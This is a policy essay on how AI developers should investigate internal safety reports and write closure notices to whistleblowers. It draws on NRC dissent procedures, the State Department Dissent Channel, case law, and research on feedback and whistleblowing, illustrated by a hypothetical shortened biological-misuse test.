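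English judges have also argued that people cannot find a mistake in reasoning they have not seen. The House of Lords' *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993) concerned four men serving life sentences for murder, for whom the Home Secretary had fixed minimum periods to be served as punishment. Each man could work out roughly how long his period was, but not why the Home Secretary had chosen it. Lord Mustill, who gave the main judgment, accepted that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. But he held that refusing them here was unfair, partly because a prisoner had almost no other way to discover whether the decision had gone wrong.

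The government had argued that the prisoners already knew the facts of their crimes. Lord Mustill answered that they did not know what the Home Secretary had made of those facts. A developer would deserve the same answer if it told the researcher that everybody already knew how many tasks the team had run.

*Doody* does not bind private companies, and it concerned prison terms rather than closed safety reports. English courts also require less explanation when a decision rests on expert judgement. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* describes a challenge to a rating by a higher-education funding council. Mr Justice Sedley did not require reasons because the rating was not strange enough in itself to call for an explanation. Oxford University Press' *Reasons* describes a case in which the Court of Appeal did require them, from a board that had awarded a prison officer less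 than half of what an employment tribunal would have given. By analogy, a routine closure may need little explanation, but a test at a fifth of its required size looks odd enough to need one.

### Objections to written grounds

Writing out the grounds for a decision takes time, and the people who can do it usually have other work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended that the NRC speed up its program and develop "off-ramps", or ways for a case to leave the full procedure early. This is a fair complaint about long procedures, but it is a weak reason to omit a short explanation. In *South Bucks DC v Porter (No 2)*, a dispute over planning permission for a mobile home, the House of Lords held that official reasons must be intelligible and adequate but can be brief (described in *Building*).

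A developer may also not welcome the commitment that Schauer described. It may regret a reason it gave for one model when the next behaves differently, and its lawyers may worry about who will read the file. In September 2026, for example, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC for written objections by NRC staff while examining the agency's overhaul of its rules. But a developer that records no grounds still has the researcher's report and the test logs, and would have to defend its decision without a record of its reasons.

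Developers that must give reasons can fall back on boilerplate. A sentence such as "the evidence we reviewed did not support the concern" would fit almost any report, so it probably doesn't explain why a particular one was closed. Boilerplate is harder to write when developers must give a separate finding on each question, with at least one fact that the reporter could check.

A more worrying problem is that people can decide first and write their reasons afterwards. A manager who wants to release a model can usually find a respectable argument for 40 tasks, and writing it down may make a hasty choice look careful. Companies can limit this by fixing the questions early, recording the facts before anybody gives an opinion on the risk, and having one person make the findings and another decide what to do. The NRC's panel sends its report to the employee as well as to the manager who decides,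 so the employee can see when the manager departs from it. According to POGO, a manager at the Department of Energy needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations. These measures cannot reveal a person's real motives, but other people can still test the claims in a rationalisation.

### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinions program

The NRC created the program in 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. A related procedure, non-concurrence, covers drafts. The employee describes the position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and proposes alternatives. The table gives the stages and time goals in the 2023 directive.

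| Stage | What happens | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The program manager accepts the case, or explains why not and suggests other routes | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The employee and the responsible manager may try to settle the matter informally | 10 |
| Forming a panel | The agency appoints a panel, normally of three, with one member from the employee's list if there is one | 10 |
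| Panel report | The panel agrees the issues with the employee, examines records, interviews people and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager, whom the panel's advice does not bind, sends the employee a decision with its rationale and any follow-up actions | 30 |
| Appeal | An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's top career official or, in some cases, to the commissioners | 77 |

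Critics doubt that the panels are independent enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that an employee can nominate only one member of a panel of at least three, so people sympathetic to the objection will never have a majority. But a majority chosen by the employee would be no more neutral. The larger weakness is that all the panel members normally work for the agency whose position is in dispute.

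The program was also slow. According to POGO, most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a goal of 120. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC cut its goal for a decision from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. The agency now ranks each case by its importance for safety, does not re-examine issues it has already addressed, and frees the assigned staff from other work. In two trials on non-concurrences, it took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the NRC's operations chief, said that reviews would be just as thorough. That will be difficult in complicated cases, since the panel used to have 75 business days for its report alone.

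### What users of the program reported

In its own assessment, the NRC (2014) counted 28 cases and 24 decisions since 2004. It surveyed the 12 users of the process who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight thought the panel was knowledgeable, impartial and timely, and seven believed the process had added value to the final decision. These are good results, but the survey excluded everyone who had quit. Eight users called the panels timely even though most cases overran, which suggests that users care less about speed than managers do.

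Survey results on retaliation were much worse. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes how people who had filed non-concurrences answered. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said that the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

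In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had used the NRC's Differing Professional Opinions program reported negative consequences, but there were so few of them that the result is of limited use. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which contains the agency's study of reprisals, blacks out their number for that reason. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* could conclude only that there was at least one.

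The study also shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings just after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the cause. The agency found about five reports of reprisal over three years and had no central record of them. In a 2015 survey of all staff, about 15% said they would not use either procedure, and 82% of those people feared negative consequences. A panel, written reasons and an appeal did not make all employees feel safe. A developer that copies them will also have to monitor reporters' ratings and assignments.

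### The State Department's Dissent Channel

POGO distinguishes between procedures that resolve a dispute, like the NRC's, and those that only carry dissent to senior officials. The best-known example of the second kind is the Dissent Channel, which the State Department created in 1971. When POGO reviewed it in 2020, diplomats could send a message to the policy planning staff in the Secretary of State's office and usually received a reply within 60 days. The channel had no panel to establish the facts, and the department did not have to resolve the dispute.

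The replies often did not address the substance of the memos. Several former employees told POGO that recent replies might only restate the administration's position. One diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq could not recall any formal reply, and heard informally, much later, that the memo had merit. Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, staff used the channel only five to ten times a year. Some former officials thought this could also mean that people felt able to disagree in less formal ways.

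The department prohibits retaliation, but it has happened. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against a labour officer, Arthur Purcell, who had criticized the Australian government in the channel. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did not punish the ambassador. In the 1990s the inspector general confirmed that the ambassador to Ireland had retaliated against two subordinates over their dissent. The inspector general did not substantiate two later allegations, from 2014 and 2015. The department publishes no figures on use or retaliation, so outsiders cannot tell how typical these cases are.

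A developer that promises only to tell reporters when its review has concluded offers something closer to the Dissent Channel than to the NRC's program. That may be enough for an employee who wants leaders to hear an opinion about strategy, but it is a poor way to handle the 40-task report, which contains answerable questions.

### How an internal review should work

The person who hears an internal review should not work under the first decision-maker or on the same team. If the developer's board has a safety committee, a member of that committee would be a good choice. The reviewer needs the original report, the findings, the reporter's objections and a written response from the person who closed the case, much as the NRC requires for an appeal.

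The grounds for review should be narrow enough that the reporter cannot simply argue the case again. The NRC asks employees to concentrate on technical flaws in the decision. A developer could allow a review when the decision-maker overlooked evidence, misread the framework, had a conflict of interest or left one of the questions unanswered. Disagreement about how much risk is acceptable should not be enough by itself, but the reviewer should reopen that judgement if it rested on a factual error, such as the belief that the team had run all 200 tasks.

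Deadlines have to work for the reporter as well as the company. If the developer copied the NRC's limit of 15 business days for requesting a review, the researcher who received the notice of 9 October 2026 could ask for one until 30 October. If it also copied the NRC's 2023 goal of 77 business days for an appeal, the answer might not arrive until mid-February 2027. The 120-day period in which the researcher could take the concern to the SEC and keep the original reporting date would already have ended on 12 January. A four-week limit for answering would be better, because the researcher would have the answer by 27 November.

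Even four weeks is too long if the model is due for release sooner. NASA usually puts a contested decision on hold, but a manager may go ahead after formally accepting responsibility for the risk. A developer could adopt the same rule. Somebody would then have to sign a statement before the release saying that the test had 40 tasks and that they accepted the risk anyway.

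## Writing the closure notice

The decision-maker's page of findings supplies most of the content of the closure notice. Someone still has to rewrite the findings for the reporter, decide what to leave out and explain what the reporter can do next. A poor notice can waste a careful inquiry, because the notice is usually all that the reporter sees of it.

### What the notice should contain

The notice should begin with the concern as the company understood it, so that the reporter can see whether the inquiry answered the right question. It should then list the records and people the investigator consulted, so that the reporter can notice if something is missing. Section 1213 of the U.S. Code (2023) sets similar requirements for federal agencies. When an agency has to investigate a whistleblower's disclosure, its report must summarise the information that prompted the investigation, describe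 how the agency conducted it and summarise the evidence.

The company should then give its finding on each question, with the rule or judgement behind it. If a clause in the safety framework settled the question, the company should quote it. If an expert judged a risk acceptable, the company should tell the reporter what limit the expert applied and the main reason for the judgement. It should also tell the reporter which parts of the concern were right, even if it decided not to act on them.

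The rest of the notice covers what the company has done or will do, what it has withheld and why, how to ask for an internal review, and the right to report externally. A reminder of that right would tell OpenAI's staff nothing new, though some companies may worry that it could look like an invitation to complain. OpenAI's policy already tells staff that they can go to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and it points them to the California Attorney General's hotline. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires the Office of Special Counsel to give federal employees a similar reminder. If the office does not pass a disclosure to the head of the agency concerned, it must tell the person why and name other offices that could receive it.

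A contact for questions is also worth including. A 1994 law requires the Special Counsel's closing letters to give the name and telephone number of an employee who is available to answer reasonable questions about the investigation, the facts and the law. A short call could clear up a misunderstanding that would otherwise lead to a request for review.

If the company closes a report as a duplicate or as out of scope, the notice can be two or three sentences that give the ground and say who is now dealing with the matter. The Special Counsel can end some cases quickly, for example when it has already investigated the same allegation or has no jurisdiction, but it still has to tell the person the basis within 30 days.

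### Three notices for the 40-task report

The three invented notices below are based on the same findings. The head of testing approved 40 tasks that only the safety committee had the authority to approve, but the model scored far too low to need extra safeguards.

The bare notice is the one the researcher received on 9 October:

> Reviewed with appropriate stakeholders; no further action.

The researcher can check only that the report is closed. They can't contest a finding, because the developer hasn't given one. If they asked for an internal review, they could only repeat the original report.

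A partial notice might read:

> We looked into your concern about the biological-misuse test. The team ran 40 tasks, and the head of testing approved that number before the run. We consider the remaining risk acceptable and have closed your report.

This gives the researcher two facts to check. They can look up the framework, see that only the committee may approve a smaller test, and object. But they can't contest the judgement about risk, because the developer left out both the score and the limit. The notice is also misleading, although every sentence in it is true. A reporter who didn't know the framework well would conclude that the team had followed it. In that respect the partial notice is worse than the bare one, because a reporter who receives the bare one knows they have no answer.

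An adequate notice takes about 250 words:

> You reported on 14 September that the team ran only 40 tasks in the biological-misuse test, although our safety framework requires 200. We searched the logs of the three systems the team uses, read the framework in force that day and the written approvals, and interviewed the head of testing. An expert who had no part in the test reviewed the results. You were right on both points. The team ran 40 tasks and did no other run, and nobody asked the safety committee, which alone can approve fewer than 200. We still consider the risk acceptable. Extra safeguards apply to a model that can solve half the tasks. The team chose its 40 at random and the model solved 4, so it could probably solve between 3% and 24% of all such tasks. The model remains available. The team will run the other 160 tasks by 23 October, and we will send you the score. The committee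 now has to approve any shortened test before it starts. We have withheld the tasks for security reasons and any personnel matters for privacy. You can ask the independent director named below to review this decision until 30 October, and you will have an answer by 27 November. You can report to the California Attorney General or another authority at any time, whether or not you ask for a review. The compliance officer named below can answer questions.

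The researcher can now test the reasoning at several points. If they know that the team also uses a fourth system, they can point out that the log search was incomplete. If they know that the team did not choose its tasks at random, they can challenge the estimate and the judgement that depends on it. They can check on 23 October whether the promised score has arrived. They also know that the developer departed from its framework, which in California may be a legal violation that they can report.

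The researcher may read all this and still think the developer should withdraw the model until the full test is complete. That is a disagreement about how much risk to accept, and a longer notice would probably not settle it.

### Which reasons justify withholding information

A cautious company lawyer would want to cut much of the adequate notice. Some of the usual reasons are good, but most justify removing a detail, not the whole explanation.

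The privacy of an accused person justifies leaving out names and penalties, but not the finding. The developer could write that "the person who approved the test did not have the authority to do so", although in a small team everybody will know who that was. Omitting names protects the accused more from strangers who later see the notice than from the reporter, who may have named them in the report.

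If the notice leaves out penalties, the reporter may conclude that nobody faced any consequences. This may be becoming more common. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which draws on reports to 4,052 organisations, companies responded to substantiated reports in 2025 with more training and formal discipline, and in several categories ended people's employment less often. Colleagues are less likely to notice those milder measures. A developer can partly make up for the omission by describing changes to its procedures, since these don't reveal anyone's private information.

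Legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications between a client and its lawyers out of court, can justify withholding a lawyer's advice on whether the developer broke the law, because sharing that advice might waive the protection. But privilege doesn't cover the number of tasks. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts.

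Companies often ask lawyers to run the whole inquiry, and can then argue that every interview note is privileged. A developer that wants to be able to explain its decisions can instead have compliance staff establish the facts and ask its lawyers for separate advice. Invoking privilege could also weaken an employee's position in a later retaliation case, and AIWI criticises OpenAI's policy for giving no assurance that the company won't invoke it over discussions of reports and investigations.

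Trade secrets and model security deserve more weight at an AI developer than at most companies. A list of the questions the model answered correctly could help someone misuse the model if anyone forwarded the notice. A total, such as 4 out of 40, is usually much less risky. How much detail to give also depends on what the reporter can already see. An evaluations researcher has probably read the tasks, but an engineer on the payment system has not.

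When the explanation really depends on sensitive material, the developer can give it in a spoken briefing and show the documents without handing them over. The reporter then has nothing in writing to leak or to quote in a request for review, so the developer should also provide a short written note listing the questions it covered and its finding on each. In Ireland, a briefing alone would not be enough when the law requires written reasons.

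If the reporter isn't allowed to see the material at all, somebody with the necessary clearance can read the complete file and tell them in writing whether the withheld parts support the stated ground. This reader should work outside the reporting line of everyone involved, and could be an independent director or an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. Similarly, under the U.S. Code, if a disclosure involves foreign intelligence and the law forbids releasing the information, the Special Counsel must send it to the National Security Advisor and the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. Somebody therefore still receives the concern, even though secrecy limits who may examine it. The reporter has to trust the reader's word, which will be easier if they can ask the reader questions and the reader has nothing to gain from the model's release.

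An open investigation is a good reason to say little, but it should rarely affect a closure notice, because closure normally means that the investigation is over. The exception is when a second investigation into the same events is still open, for example by the police or by the team that handles misconduct. The developer should then tell the reporter which part it has closed and give a date for the next message about the rest. NAVEX warns that many cases marked as closed on the day they arrive are still under investigation in another department, so a closure notice in those cases would be untrue.

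The inquiry and any copies of the notice sent to managers are more likely to expose an anonymous reporter than the notice itself, which only the reporter should receive. If only three people knew about the 40-task run, questions about that run would point to one of them. ASIC's *Good practices for handling whistleblower disclosures* (2023), a review of seven large firms by Australia's corporate regulator, describes how some firms reduced this risk. When a focused investigation could reveal who had reported, they first sent specially trained staff to review the culture of the whole unit, and based any further inquiry on the findings. A developer could similarly count the tasks in every dangerous-capability test since June, then tell the reporter what it found about the 40-task run without showing the team that anyone had complained about it.

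Unlike the other reasons for withholding an explanation, fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit grows stronger when the reporter is right. The fear is realistic, because the adequate notice contains an admission that California's Attorney General could use in seeking a penalty. But a court could order the developer to produce the logs and the approval record even if it had withheld the explanation. If it emerged that the developer knew about the breach when it sent the partial notice, that notice would also become damaging evidence.

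Congress dealt with this problem for the Special Counsel by barring the use of the office's closing statement as evidence in a judicial or administrative proceeding without the recipient's consent. A similar law for companies would let them write more frankly while still allowing an employee to produce a misleading notice in court. But it would also prevent an attorney general from relying on an honest notice without the employee's agreement, so legislators might hesitate. No such rule protects a developer's notices today, and marking them "confidential" does not provide that protection.

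Until that changes, careful drafting is the best protection. The developer can state the fact that the committee did not approve the test without drawing the legal conclusion that SB 53 was violated. A lawyer can check the notice for accuracy but should not decide whether the reporter receives any reasons. Explaining the closure only in conversation offers less protection than it seems to, because the reporter can take notes and testify about what they heard.

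### Reaching an anonymous reporter

A two-way portal typically gives an anonymous reporter a case number and a password when they file. The company posts questions there during the inquiry and the notice at the end, and the reporter logs in to read them and reply. OpenAI describes its own portal, the Integrity Line, in similar terms. It may ask an anonymous reporter for more information or a meeting, which the reporter can refuse, and it has no access to metadata that would reveal who they are. (A cautious reporter would still avoid using a company laptop, since many employers monitor the devices they own.)

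The weakness of this system is that the reporter has to come back. ASIC (2025) surveyed 134 Australian companies and found that 86% had a dedicated channel through which anonymous reporters could communicate with investigators and receive updates. But at the median organisation in NAVEX's data, the reporter returned to the system at least once for only 31% of anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26% in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36%. The figure includes people who logged in once, the day after filing, and never saw the outcome, so the share who read a closure notice is probably lower. The data cover all kinds of reports to NAVEX's customers, most of which are not AI companies, and researchers worried about a dangerous model may be more likely to return.

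If an anonymous reporter doesn't log back in, the investigator can't find out which model and which test run the report concerned, and may close it as too vague. This may partly explain why companies in NAVEX's data substantiate about a third of anonymous reports but half of those from named people, although the two groups may also report different things. The reporter also doesn't read the closure notice and misses the deadline for requesting a review. The company can't tell whether the reporter was satisfied, lost the password or became too frightened to log in. The reporter may assume that nothing happened and go to a regulator about a problem that the company has already fixed.

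A developer can reduce these failures when the report arrives, because only then does it know the reporter is looking at the screen. The portal should display the dates on which to check for messages. A large developer in California has to provide monthly updates, so it could show the date of the first one. The portal could also let the reporter leave a private email address that only the outside operator can see, and send an alert there without any details. After closure, the notice should stay available for at least a year. The period for requesting a review could begin when the reporter first opens the notice, with a final limit of perhaps six months so that old cases end.

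For people who never return, the company can publish an explanation where they are likely to see it. In *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust*, Transparency International recommends sharing outcomes and even anonymised case summaries. The developer in the example might tell all its research staff that it had reviewed recent tests, found one with too few tasks and changed its approval procedure. The person who filed the report would recognise the case, but so might the head of testing, who could then wonder who had complained. A quarterly summary of several cases is safer than an announcement about one. If there are too few cases for a summary to protect the reporter's identity, the developer can announce the new procedure without mentioning that anyone reported a problem.

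### How a board or outside auditor can test the notices

The measures companies commonly use for their whistleblowing programmes reveal little about whether they explain results to reporters. In ASIC's survey, 61% of companies tracked the number of reports, 46% the type of conduct, 45% the outcomes of investigations and 37% the time taken. These were the most common measures, and reasons given to reporters were not among them. The survey also found that 30% of companies did not review the effectiveness of their programme at all. ISO's guideline includes both indicators and internal audits, so a company that follows it can add a check on closure notices to a process it already has.

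The auditor should start with a complete list of closed reports and draw the sample personally, because a compliance team that chose the files might pick its best ones. Comparing the list with the portal's record of cases would show whether any are missing. For each file, the auditor should read the evidence and findings before the notice, then check whether the notice states a ground, whether that ground matches the one in the file, and whether the notice includes a fact the reporter could verify, gives the route to internal review and explains anything withheld. The files should reach the auditor without the reporters' names wherever possible.

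Some files deserve attention whether or not they are in the sample. These include same-day closures, given NAVEX's warning, and safety reports that the company found to be correct but did not act on. ASIC's 2023 review describes a comparable practice, in which a board committee received information about every substantiated report that did not lead to someone losing their job. It also describes executives reviewing whistleblowers' complaints about how the firm had handled their reports. A board could ask to see those complaints too.

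The following figures are invented. A developer closes 120 reports in a year, and an auditor draws 30 of them at random. The last two rows come from the company's register and cover the whole year.

| Check | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Notice states a ground | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Notice states the ground recorded in the file | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Auditor thinks the closure was wrong | 3 of 30 | 10% |
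| Reporter asked for an internal review | 6 of 120 | 5% |
| Reviewer reversed the closure | 3 of 6 | 50% |

Three of the 18 notices that stated a ground gave one that did not match the file. Simply counting the notices that state a ground would have missed this. It is a more serious fault than giving no ground, because those reporters received an explanation that was not the real one. The sample is small, so the share of all 120 notices that state a ground could plausibly be between 45% and 75%. That range is still narrow enough to show the board that many reporters are not getting reasons.

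Wrong closures can go unreviewed, so six review requests in a year are weak evidence that reporters were satisfied. Three wrong closures in a sample of 30 suggest about 12 in the year, though the real number could be as low as four or as high as about 30. Reviews corrected only three. The auditor can look for an explanation by comparing the notices sent to reporters who asked for a review with those sent to reporters who didn't. If all six requests came from people whose notices stated grounds, the others may have stayed silent because they had nothing specific to contest.

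If half of the requests for review succeed, first decisions may be careless, but the reviewer is evidently independent enough to overturn them. A reversal rate of zero over several years would be more worrying, particularly if the auditor kept finding mistakes in the sampled decisions.

Counting also doesn't measure whether reporters understood or believed what they read, so the auditor should ask them, through the portal if they are anonymous. Whistleblowing International Network's *TI & TI Ireland Publish New Guidance and Blog* (2025) describes a monitoring framework from Transparency International whose indicators include users' trust and incidents of retaliation. People who never log in will not answer, so the results will probably look better than they should.

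An AI developer may close only a dozen safety reports in a year. Percentages would mean very little with so few cases, but a director could read every file and its notice in an afternoon.

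## Studies of how feedback and silence affect employees

Nobody seems to have tested whether employees behave differently when a company explains why it closed their safety report. The closest experiments concern rejected suggestions and pay cuts. Studies of real whistleblowers mostly show what people do when their employer ignores them, and the large data sets on company hotlines don't record what the company told the person who reported. Edirisinghe and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have focused on what happens before and during whistleblowing, although more now study the aftermath, particularly what whistleblowers suffer.

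### Experiments on rejected suggestions

King, Ryan and Van Dyne (2019), in *Voice resilience*, asked whether people keep making suggestions after a manager turns one down. In their experiment, 223 students played interns at a marketing firm and suggested improvements to its advertisements. Each student received one of four rejections, which varied in how considerate and how specific about the reasons they were, and then had another chance to make suggestions. Students who received a considerate rejection felt safer speaking up and were more likely to do it again. Specific reasons made no such difference. A survey of 197 workers, who described a time when a supervisor rejected their suggestion, had similar results.

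The "specific" explanations in this experiment may not have been very specific, which weakens the case that a kind refusal would do as well as a detailed one. In an earlier version with almost the same set-up, reported in King's (2015) master's thesis *Voice Resilience*, 324 students rated how specific the explanations were on a five-point scale. The vague ones scored 1.9 and the specific ones only 2.4, below the middle of the scale, although a small pilot group had rated the specific ones much higher. The experiment therefore compared vague explanations with slightly less vague ones, and it can't show that a researcher would gain nothing from learning that the model solved 4 of 40 tasks.

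The thesis also tested silence, with some students learning that the firm would not use their suggestions but hearing nothing from the supervisor. These students were more likely to think that speaking up was a waste of time than students who had received a specific and considerate explanation, but they did not differ detectably from students who had received a poor one. The comparison with a poor explanation is the nearest thing to a test of the notice "reviewed with appropriate stakeholders; no further action", and it suggests that such a notice may discourage people about as much as no answer. But each condition had only 25 to 35 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

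In King's data, students' belief that speaking up works predicted how many suggestions they made the second time, but feeling safe did not. A research summary by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) likewise cites evidence that apathy may keep more employees quiet than fear does. A promise not to retaliate addresses fear but does little for an employee who thinks nobody reads the reports.

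These results are fragile. In the thesis, the effect of considerate wording was no longer statistically significant when King left out controls for personality. The thesis and the later experiment are also too similar to count as independent confirmations. And the students had little to lose if a fictional supervisor ignored their ideas about a flyer.

The experiments still suggest an easy improvement to closure notices, which is to add a sentence of thanks. The 250-word notice on the 40-task report tells the researcher "You were right on both points" but never thanks them. In *How bosses react influences whether workers speak up* (2019), a Rice University press release about the research, King also advises managers who can't explain fully because of confidentiality to say so. But success in the experiments meant that employees made further suggestions, and a company could achieve that with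 a warm letter that conceals a bad decision. The researcher would keep filing reports and still be unable to check any of the answers.

### What happened when a company explained a pay cut

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, compared two ways of explaining a pay cut to employees. An American manufacturer had lost two large contracts and cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one plant, the company president held a 90-minute meeting, showed charts of the cash-flow problem, expressed regret and spent about an hour answering questions. At the other, a vice-president announced the cut in 15 minutes and offered to take one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Greenberg randomly assigned the explanations to the two plants. A third plant, which had no pay cut, served as a comparison.

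Greenberg measured theft as the share of tools, supplies and other inventory that the company could not account for. The staff who counted the inventory did not know what the study was testing.

| Plant | Inventory unaccounted for during the cut | Resignations during the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1 of 63 |
| Pay cut, brief explanation | 8.9% | 12 of 52 |
| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 of 65 |

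Theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly before or after the pay cut. The differences during the cut were large, but only one plant received each explanation, so something else about the plants could have caused them. Greenberg also could not separate the effect of the information from the effects of the regret or the speaker's rank.

The vice-president did tell the workers at that plant that the company had lost its contracts, so Greenberg compared a brief reason with a full explanation. The workers who got only the brief reason reacted badly. This is some evidence against reading the EU directive to mean that "closed for lack of evidence" is a sufficient reason.

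AI developers have more reason to worry about resignations than about missing tools, because experienced evaluations researchers are hard to replace. But the comparison with the factory workers is loose, because they were losing their own money, while a person who reports a shortened test is usually worried about harm to others.

Other research supports Greenberg's result. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's *To justify or excuse?* (2003) combined 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fairly people felt treated and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The benefit was larger when the outcome was unfavourable, which is how most reporters would see a closure with no action. However, as King points out, none of the combined studies looked at how managers explain turning down an employee's suggestion.

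In the meta-analysis, excuses also worked better than justifications. An excuse blames circumstances outside the speaker's control, while a justification defends the decision as the right one. Companies may therefore be tempted to say "we had no time to run more tasks" when in fact they judged 40 tasks to be enough. This may not work on people who speak up, because students in King's thesis reacted much the same whether the supervisor blamed a lack of resources or the quality of their ideas. A researcher with access to the project schedule might also discover that the excuse was false.

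### What whistleblowers do when nobody acts

Researchers can't ethically ignore whistleblowers at random, so they rely on records and surveys. *Whistleblowing* (2013), by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, analysed 1,000 cases from the charity's British advice line from August 2009 to December 2010. In 74% of them, the wrongdoing harmed people outside the workforce, such as patients or customers, so the cases resemble AI safety reports more than a pay cut does.

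About 60% of callers did not mention any response from management, good or bad. In the callers' view, the most common result was that the employer did nothing about the concern. But the advisers took notes to give advice, so they may not have recorded every employer's reply. The charity learned the final outcome in only 62 cases, and in half of those the wrongdoing had stopped.

*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) looks at the 868 callers in this sample who had raised their concern, and records whom they approached on each of their first four attempts.

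| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside it | Trade union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

An employer usually gets one or two chances to respond before the employee goes elsewhere or gives up, and 44% of these callers had raised the concern only once. The number of people who reported externally peaked at 115 on the second attempt and had fallen to 11 by the fourth, but the external share of reports kept rising because even more people stopped reporting internally. Some of them may have given up, while others may have succeeded or stopped phoning the charity.

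After a first report to a line manager, only 11% of callers thought that the wrongdoing had stopped or that a serious investigation was under way, compared with 38% for specialist channels such as compliance teams and hotlines, and 53% for regulators. The last two percentages are each based on about 20 cases. A developer could take this as modest support for having a compliance team.

These percentages depend on what employers told the callers. A company that investigated thoroughly but never told the caller would look the same in the data as one that did nothing. Some of the regulators' apparent advantage could come from better communication, but the study can't show how much.

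The sample also over-represents failed reports, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips acknowledge, because people whose first report succeeded have little reason to phone an advice line. A broader survey by the same charity, of more than 2,000 working adults, found a similar pattern. Of those who called themselves whistleblowers, 52% said their employer had denied or ignored the concern, according to RAI's *UK: Half of whistleblowers ‘dismissed or forced to resign’*. Only a third described a positive reaction.

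These studies don't show that employees go to regulators because they weren't given reasons. The nearest evidence is a study of the Norwegian public sector by Skivenes and Trygstad (2010), which Vandekerckhove and Phillips review. It found that 36% of whistleblowers had reported again after their first report led to no improvement, explanation or clarification, which it called "strong whistleblowing". Under this definition, an explanation could count as a satisfactory response, but the definition doesn't separate explaining from fixing the problem. Rothschild and Miethe's interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, covered in the same review, put more emphasis on retaliation. Managers' attempts to discredit whistleblowers turned many of them into determined opponents.

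The order in which callers told people may be more useful to an AI developer than the percentages. Three-quarters of the callers first went to a line manager or someone higher in management, and most people who used a specialist channel had already told somebody else. A manager's informal answer may therefore decide whether a researcher thinks reporting is worthwhile, weeks before a compliance officer drafts a notice. The manager can also often guess who filed an anonymous report, having already heard the concern.

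### Two American statistics about internal reporting

According to the SEC's 2021 figure, about three-quarters of its award winners had reported internally first. That figure leaves out employees who gave up and those whose company fixed the problem after an internal report, so it doesn't measure how often internal reporting works. Australian surveys of public-sector workers, also reviewed by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, included people who had not won awards. In those surveys, 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% stayed there.

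The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has given two figures for the share of retaliation cases that involve people who reported internally. In December 2025, it gave a figure of 95% for retaliation cases documented by the SEC. A month later, it cited research by Kohn and colleagues for a figure of over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figures cover different groups of cases, so one does not confirm the other.

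Neither version proves that internal channels are dangerous, because the percentage would be high even if internal reporting were no riskier than going to a regulator. Suppose that 950 employees report internally and 50 go to a regulator, and that employers retaliate against 10% of each group. Of the 100 victims, 95 would have reported internally. To compare the risks, a researcher would also need to know how many people reported internally without retaliation, and those people don't appear in retaliation cases. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, and there are sound legal reasons for caution, including the *Digital Realty* ruling, but this statistic adds little to them.

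Neither figure shows what the employer said in reply, so neither can tell a developer whether explaining closures would prevent retaliation or external reports.

### Hotline use, lawsuits and closure times

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. In a summary of an earlier version, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they reported that a company whose use of its system was one standard deviation higher (a substantial but not extreme difference) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

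The most likely explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them. Another possibility is that well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their reporting systems more were more profitable, and that companies with weaker governance were less likely to use them actively. But companies with more wrongdoing should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit. Directors should take the association seriously, though the study doesn't show how much of it the hotline caused.

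The 2018 version found no association between use of the system and external whistleblowing, so it gives directors no reason to expect that a busy hotline will keep complaints away from regulators.

The study relates indirectly to closure notices. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, its measures of active use include how often management follows up on reports, but a manager can review a report carefully without ever writing back to the person who sent it.

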